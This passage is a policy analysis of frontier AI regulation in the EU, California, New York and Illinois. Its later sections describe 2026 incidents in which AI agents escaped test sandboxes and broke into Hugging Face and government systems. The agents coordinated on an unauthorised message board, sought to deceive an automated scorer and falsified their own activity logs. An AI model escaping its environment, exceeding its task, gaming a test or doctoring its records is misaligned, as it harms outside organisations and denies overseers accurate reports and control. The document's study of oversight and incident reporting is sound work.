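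In March 2025, the third draft of the Code moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess to a list of risks to consider. Civil-society groups objected, but the final Code kept a short compulsory list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Companies wanted a shorter list, but the change isn't clear evidence of regulatory capture, because some safety researchers wanted one too. They feared that a long list would distract developers from catastrophic risks.

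American companies also sought help from their own government. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* reports that Google advised the White House in March 2025 to avoid disclosure rules like those under discussion in the EU and to deter foreign governments from restricting American AI. Business groups including the US Chamber of Commerce made similar complaints. The next month, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code. The timing suggests that the lobbying may have had some effect in Washington, though officials there already disliked EU technology rules. The Commission went ahead with the Code, and Google signed it.

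European industry did better with the 2026 amendments, known as the AI omnibus. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses. Governments and members of Parliament reached a deal on 7 May 2026. It postponed the rules for AI in areas such as employment and education to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028. The deal also took machinery out of the Act and left it to a separate regulation. Siemens and ASML had lobbied hard for this change, according to in.gr's *Η Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση απλοποίησε τον αυστηρότερο νόμο για την AI* (2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament, called it a first step towards fragmented regulation.

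The delay helped frontier developers much less, because it did not change the Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93. Member states had obvious reasons to listen to Siemens and ASML, which are large European manufacturers. OpenAI and Anthropic had no comparable group of governments supporting them in Brussels.

Just before enforcement began, the French non-profit SaferAI and other civil-society groups urged the Commission in a letter to use its powers "with confidence and resolve" and to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Commission sent its first requests for information about three weeks after the powers took effect. The letter may have helped prompt them, but a stronger reason was probably that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had just broken into other organisations' systems.

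The compliance dialogues now give developers regular access to the officials who supervise them. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said that some developers received no request for information because the Commission had already talked closely with them. This saves work and rewards openness. But the talks are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a company avoided formal questions because of good answers or good relations with the staff.

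### Model access before and after August

In spring 2026 the Commission wanted to examine Claude Mythos Preview but could not compel Anthropic to give it access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access, while OpenAI offered its GPT-5.5 Cyber model unasked. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier promised that after August the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos if it needed it.

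Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, by June, but the agency could test the model only after months of negotiations because the US government had restricted distribution abroad. A European official told AFP, in Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026), that this could happen again. The Act gives the Commission little power over a model that is not on sale in the EU, and a British right to model access would have the same limit.

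### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but the news service MLex reported them on 26 August.) One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other asked developers of the most advanced models about security, independent testing and how they monitor models after release.

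In an interview on 9 October, Virkkunen named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as recipients (dpa, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins, but the AI Office had found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies a second set of questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe. Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had reported incidents, and officials had said in July that both had briefed them before going public. But she admitted that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).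 She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A reporting duty cannot solve that problem, because developers can only report incidents they have noticed.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people saying the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent questions and was assessing the answers. Formal proceedings would be a step towards a possible fine, but would not establish that either company had broken the law.

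### Whether the research exemption covers the break-ins

The break-ins happened during tests, and under Article 2(8) the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes models at that stage from the definition of a general-purpose model. Several lawyers have therefore concluded that the Act does not cover the break-ins.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a middle position. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they become applicable if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This makes sense as policy, because the exemption exists to protect research and does not protect outsiders from unregulated research. However, it is hard to find a basis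 for this position in the legal text.

One possible basis is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data. An agent that breaks out of a simulation doesn't fit that definition well.

Article 55 offers a better argument, because it requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies can reply that Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models, and that a model still in testing is not yet one. But Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission as soon as they know a model will cross the threshold, which suggests that the Act covers at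 least some models before their release.

The facts may matter more than either argument. If some of the agents ran on models that were already on sale in the EU, the exemption would give their developer much less protection, so the AI Office has good reason to ask which models were involved. The duties already applied when the attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. It might find it easier to build a case on what the companies did after that date, such as whether they revised their risk assessments or reported later incidents on time.

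### Too burdensome or too weak

Opponents of the Act can cite the EU's own lawmakers, who acknowledge in the opening recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected. However, the lawmakers attribute this to late technical standards and late national preparations for high-risk uses, neither of which has much to do with frontier models. The large developers already write safety frameworks and system cards, so the Code's documents add modest work for them. The burden is more serious for a smaller company such as Mistral. Developers also face uncertainty, because they cannot easily plan tests around an exemption that stops applying when something goes wrong.

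Other critics say the Act leaves out too much. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, said in September that the exemption left Europeans at the mercy of "dangerous experiments". They also regret that the EU dropped plans to make AI companies liable for the damage they cause. Regnier disputes the first complaint, saying the Act can apply from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU market.

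Specialised biological models are another gap. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, argues that the Commission's guidance appears to limit the Act mainly to language models. A model trained on biological data could help someone design a more dangerous virus and still fall outside the Act, however much computing its training took. Biden's order had a separate, lower computing threshold for such models. Hopkins thinks the AI Office could close the gap by clarifying its guidance, without changing the Act.

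Enforcement may also fail for political reasons. In July, when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". The threat is credible because European governments and businesses depend on American models and cloud services. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape how it worked for years. After four months, the Commission had asked many questions and imposed no penalties. That pace is normal for a regulator building a legal case, but OpenAI released both GPT-6 Astra and its successor in the same period.

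## Transparency laws in California and New York

In the United States, state laws impose the duties that most resemble the EU's. California has more reach than any other state because most of the leading American developers are based there. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill on frontier models in 2024 and signed a much lighter one, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 requires developers to publish how they deal with dangerous capabilities and to report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

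### The veto of SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047, by the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of his later bill, describes what SB 1047 would have required. Before training, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, have a way to shut it down completely, and take reasonable measures against critical harm. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and would have had to hire an outside auditor working to standards set by a new state board. If a model killed people or damaged property, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

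Elon Musk, the Center for AI Safety and prominent researchers supported the bill, and more than 125 actors, directors and musicians signed a letter asking Newsom to sign it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI warned that businesses would leave California, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, urged Newsom not to sign, Fortune (2024) reported. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, and Representative Zoe Lofgren also opposed the bill, and Lofgren personally lobbied state legislators, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

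Some opponents also had personal connections to the governor. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an angry opinion article, points out that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this, it "depends on who the last person on the call was". His remark is unusually frank evidence that access to decision-makers matters, but it doesn't show which call mattered or whether he would have signed without any of them. The opponents included several senior members of his own party, an advantage that Mahoney and Baumgartner associate with winning. They also needed only a veto, which leaves the law unchanged.

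Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued instead that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and did not rest on enough evidence about where AI was heading. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

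The first reason looks weak in hindsight. SB 53, which Newsom signed the next year, has the same computing threshold and applies its main duties only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, so it covers small developers even less. The two bills differ much more in what they let the state do to a company. Newsom's complaint about evidence was more consistent with his later actions, because he asked for evidence after the veto.

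### The California Report

In September 2024 Newsom asked three academics to advise him: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group published a draft in March 2025, took comments, and finished the report in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out principles under the motto "trust but verify" but does not endorse any bill.

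Bommasani and colleagues argue that the state should let developers, who know their models best, design their own safety practices, because detailed technical rules would soon be out of date. But they say the state should require developers to publish those practices and let outsiders check them. Their report cites the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer, as a warning. They accept that good evidence on many AI risks doesn't exist yet, and they value disclosure partly as a way of producing it.

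In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53, previously a narrower bill, to follow the report. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the new version as an application of "trust, but verify". The bill was amended once more in early September, according to the committee's analysis "to address opposition concerns".

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 before September 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
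|---|---|---|---|
| Size of company or model for the main duties | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Independent audits | Required | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Who can change which developers are covered | State board | Attorney General | Only the legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
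| Risk assessments of internal use | Records open to the Attorney General | Published | Confidential summaries |
| Protection for contractors who blow the whistle | | Yes | No |

The amendments are dated 5 September and the committee heard the bill on 11 September, so some groups on both sides may not have had time to update their positions, according to the analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet also wanted 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, but SB 53 gives no such period.

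Several of the report's recommendations became law, including published safety practices, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Legislators mostly left out the independent evaluation it supported. They also did not follow its advice against thresholds based on company size, which can miss a small developer with a powerful model, such as DeepSeek. The business groups quoted that advice in their objections. They were right about the risk, but extending the duties to small companies would also have given more companies a reason to fight the bill.

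### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to two groups. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning. The example model from the section on presidential orders, which used 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations and fell below Biden's threshold, would exceed California's if fine-tuning added another 5%.

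A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased model weights, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of internal use. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or other serious crime, or a model that evades control. The state doesn't specify how cautious the company must be. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

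When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. For a small company, this can be little more than the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and state how much outsiders were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. The report can come out on the day of release, so it need not give officials advance warning.

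Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The default schedule is every three months, but a company can propose another reasonable one.

Developers must also report incidents to the OES within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. The definition of an incident is narrow, partly because of the September amendments. SB 53 would require a report of foreign spies stealing a model's weights only if the theft led to death or injury. An AI agent that did $200 million of damage to another company's network would probably not count unless it had also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The EU's Code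 of Practice, by contrast, covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

The whistleblower rules forbid developers from punishing employees who warn the Attorney General, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove, to a high standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

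Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises SB 53 for protecting too few people. Its whistleblower rules cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, which excludes contractors, including many red-teamers. "Illusion" is a little strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation, and a company that breaks its own safety framework violates SB 53. The main gap is for an engineer outside the safety team who reports something dangerous that no rule or framework forbids.

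Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53's duties on large developers, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that amount in about 18 hours. Under the EU's AI Act, the same company could face a fine of €15 million. The law doesn't allow the OES to demand a model, inspect a company or delay a release.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), that version would have prohibited the release of models that posed certain risks, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* notes that this threshold would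 have covered companies with large training runs but no revenue, probably including Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after the legislature agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the penalties to a tenth of their former size. Carnegie Endowment (2026) presents the outcome as harmonisation, since a developer can now write much the same documents for both states. This was also the second time a governor had turned a bill that could restrict releases into one about disclosure.

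RAISE is stronger than SB 53 in two respects. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to oversee developers. The office can charge developers for its costs, so New York has a way to pay staff to review what the companies submit.

Illinois passed a law on the same model in July 2026 and added a requirement for annual independent audits, which California and New York had dropped. Large developers must pay for these audits from 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors need expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts, and that companies must publish a summary and a redacted report.

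| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as signed) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
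| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

TechNet objected that the Illinois bill would require private auditors to make "highly subjective" judgements, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing. WTOP News also reports that New York requires one audit, when a company first becomes large enough to qualify. But the Center for Strategic and International Studies' comparison of the laws, *Toward a Federal Framework*, found that the signed version of New York's law only calls for developers to disclose whether they use outside evaluators.

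CSIS observes that state proposals have become law when they mirror industry practice, while stricter ones have failed. Illinois is a partial exception. Its legislators estimated that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, so the three states' rules may work as a national standard unless Congress preempts them.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and at first changed fairly little about what companies published. The largest developers already had safety frameworks and system cards, and Anthropic had told legislators that the bill would formalise what it and others were already doing. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI models and loss of control. The greater change was to developers' legal obligations. A developer now risks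 a penalty if it ignores its own framework or misleads people about it, and it must publicly explain any decision to weaken it.

California was less ready than the companies. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, noted early in the year that the OES had not released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details instead. The public has learned very little from what the office received. Incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and summaries on internal use are all exempt from California's public records law. The OES and the Attorney General do not have to publish annual reports until 1 January 2027, and these will contain anonymised, combined information. Because the law covers so few developers, officials may have to keep the reports vague to avoid identifying anyone.

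The OES mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and SB 53 gives it no specialist posts or money to interpret AI reports. It has hired at least one person who knows the field, Michael Chen, formerly at Oxford. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice that Chen co-wrote, lists his new job at the OES in its biographical notes. The same notes show how small the pool of experts is. Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report, has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the 2026 report, to OpenAI.

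In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, made what seems to have been the first public allegation of a violation. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to prevent such a model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, and that it judged GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

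The dispute illustrates a weakness in letting companies write their own rules. OpenAI wrote both the condition and the test of whether the model met it. A court could still rule against the company, but someone would first have to persuade the Attorney General to sue. California did sue OpenAI in November 2026, over break-ins by its AI agents.

### What an official could check in OpenAI's framework

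The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, makes fairly definite promises. The company tests models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and improving AI itself, and rates the serious ones "High" or "Critical". A California official with only the framework, the system card and the confidential summary could check some of these promises but not others.

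| Promise | What the official could check | What the official could not check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rates each model's dangerous abilities | That a rating exists and fits the published scores | Whether OpenAI left out worse results, or the model held back during tests |
| A "High" model gets adequate safeguards before release | What the safeguards are; whether outsiders later break them | Whether they were adequate on the day of release |
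| An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the leadership | That OpenAI states the review took place | What the group advised, and whether executives overruled it |
| OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards | The change and the published reason | Whether the reason given was the real one |

Evidence from elsewhere can fill some gaps. For example, AISI's tests supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra, which gave California a check it had not funded. But no comparable outside test exists for most of what happens inside a company, so Kwon and Casper's complaint about the summaries on internal use applies to the whole right-hand column.

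Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The allegation against OpenAI fits this prediction, since it came from a private group reading public documents. If the state sues, it could ask the court for internal records. SB 53 helps a little by requiring companies that redact published documents to keep the full versions for five years.

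California began to add outside checks in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence. The legislature had removed audits from SB 53 a year earlier. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, saying that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework". In November the state went further and recommended legislation with safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers, according to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

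### Is disclosure a cheap way to learn?

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi likewise values SB 53 because it should produce evidence for later laws. The law costs companies and the state little. If eight large developers each sent four summaries a year, the OES would receive 32 documents, which one analyst could read in a few weeks.

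Judging whether a summary left out something important is harder than reading it. The analyst would need to understand the tests, compare companies and ask questions, but SB 53 gives the OES no power to compel answers. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* broadly supports the law but cautions that the summaries could become a formality that buries real warnings unless the OES analyses and shares them. Hiring two more analysts would probably help California more than lengthening the list of required topics.

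A more basic problem is that companies can choose what they reveal, which can reward vagueness. The Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its framework, so a developer that makes precise promises takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. Over time this could make frameworks less informative than when they were voluntary. The duty to justify changes and competition for customers who care about safety offer some protection, but a minimum standard for what a framework must promise would work better. Ziosi writes that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, and also wants the state to ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. Judging by the definition in SB 53, better incident reporting may require an amendment.

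The laws could also be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits a state's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually let states require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, but are much stricter about requirements to express an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that its views on catastrophic risk are equally contested opinions.

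SB 53 seems easier to defend than the social media law. Much of what it requires is factual, such as test results and whether outsiders took part, and it lets a company describe its approach in its own words. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend another California law, on disclosing training data, which xAI had challenged partly on free-speech grounds. That ruling did not settle the question. Confidential reports to the OES should be even easier to defend, since they go to a regulator and not to the public. A state that relies more on them will face less risk in court, but outsiders such as the Midas Project will have less to check.

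## AI agents' break-ins in 2026 and what governments were told

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems, mostly while their developers were testing them. California's SB 53 and the EU's duties on frontier developers were already in force, so the break-ins are a good test of how much governments learn under such laws. Governments seem to have learned most of what they know because the companies chose to tell them, sometimes months late.

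### The incidents

The largest known case involved OpenAI's models. In July the company was testing how well several of them could hack, with some of their usual safeguards off and, it believed, no route to the internet. Agents running on these models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it offers to customers.

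OpenAI's agents had already entered other systems. In May they hijacked a German website, according to a Reuters report cited by Mission Local. In June an agent researching public medical spending in Australia bypassed the blocks on a government portal for Medicare statistics. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the portal held no individual medical records.

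Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. According to its September 2026 paper, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, and found no attempt at concealment.

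In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that other developers' silence did not mean they had nothing to disclose. The warning proved right when CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* dates the Google case to May, which would mean the public learned of it about four months later.

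### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving one another messages, and some reach the internet | An OpenAI team, from around 26 May |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to a hacking test and let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software store | OpenAI's incident responders |
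| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 13 July; date of first detection unknown |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face reports the attack to law enforcement | Agencies and exact date unknown |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI agent | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI, following up a third alert, connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
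| By 21 July | OpenAI briefs the Trump administration and the European Commission | Exact dates unknown |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its agents' role | The public |
| Unknown | California's Attorney General and emergency office learn of OpenAI's role | Date and channel unknown |
| Unknown | The British government learns of OpenAI's role | Date and channel unknown |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had carried out the attack.

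Little has been made public about how the companies informed government. An unnamed source told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that OpenAI had briefed the administration before its announcement. Two days after the announcement, a White House official said that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company reported the incident to law enforcement but does not name the agencies. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to a Politico report cited in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face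 hack* (2026).

It is also unclear how much these early briefings contained. The first public statement, from OpenAI (2026) on 21 July, described a "highly isolated environment" and did not mention the warning signs of May, June and early July. Three days later, Fortune (2026) noted that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. OpenAI described the earlier signs in August, at a security conference and in its technical report. An official who knew only what was public in July would have thought the attack came without warning, although OpenAI had been seeing related behaviour for about two months.

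The White House could have set up a better channel for reporting incidents through its secret framework for testing frontier models, which it presented to companies about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Mitchell reports that the final version contained no process for public incident reporting. The companies had seen a draft and sent back changes, but at the August meeting they could not photograph the final text.

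The Australian case has clearer dates. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past behaviour. On 10 September it told the Australian agency that runs the portal, by emailing a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report software flaws. The agency took another five days to alert the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence service. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the delay, and also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

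### Whether the law required a report

SB 53 was the only state law on frontier models then in force. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why it probably did not apply to the attack on Hugging Face. Three of its four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth has three conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

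1. The model used deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.
3. The incident demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception. KQED's statement that SB 53 expressly excludes this kind of test is therefore too broad. Arnold and Llerena were unsure about the first condition, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden their actions. They thought the third was the hardest to meet.

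On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". On 26 August outside investigators reported that some agents had falsified small parts of their own activity records. Snow may still have been right, because the agents were apparently trying to fool an automated scorer and the third condition remains difficult to meet, but he answered before this evidence was public. Arnold and Llerena criticise the law because officials often can't tell whether an incident qualifies until they have the information that a report would give them.

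OpenAI could also have disclosed the agents' behaviour in May through the confidential summaries on internal use that SB 53 requires, but whether it did is unknown.

It is also uncertain whether EU law required a report, because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models in testing. The Act's research exemption may protect OpenAI less because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, although the agents' version had fewer safeguards. OpenAI briefed the Commission, but it is unknown whether it submitted a formal serious-incident report. If the Code of Practice's five-day deadline applied and began on 20 July, the briefing met it.

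OpenAI, which opposed California's stricter SB 1047, now wants the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### What METR could check

The best independent evidence comes from an investigation that OpenAI invited. Two employees of METR and one from Redwood Research, both research organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

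OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators had only about 285 transcripts at first, but when they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller set. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. The agents divided up the work, and some sacrificed their own chances of passing the test to get information for the group. In their reasoning, agents acknowledged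 that the attack was outside their task but joined because it might help the others.

METR also corrected part of OpenAI's first account, from July, which said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to deceive it. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications.

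These findings are valuable, but METR is open about what it could not check:

- **Period:** OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July. This left out the warnings in May and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own computers on 19 July.
- **Company conduct:** The agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the full extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs.
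- **The main model:** METR could not put questions to it, because OpenAI had shut it down. Nor did METR investigate how training had produced the behaviour.
- **Records:** METR depended on what OpenAI supplied. By tracing a random sample of 100 messages, it estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.
- **Analysis:** The transcripts were so long that METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of them. It caught several mistakes and could not rule out deliberate deception.
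- **Publication:** OpenAI could remove any non-public information and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where it notes this.

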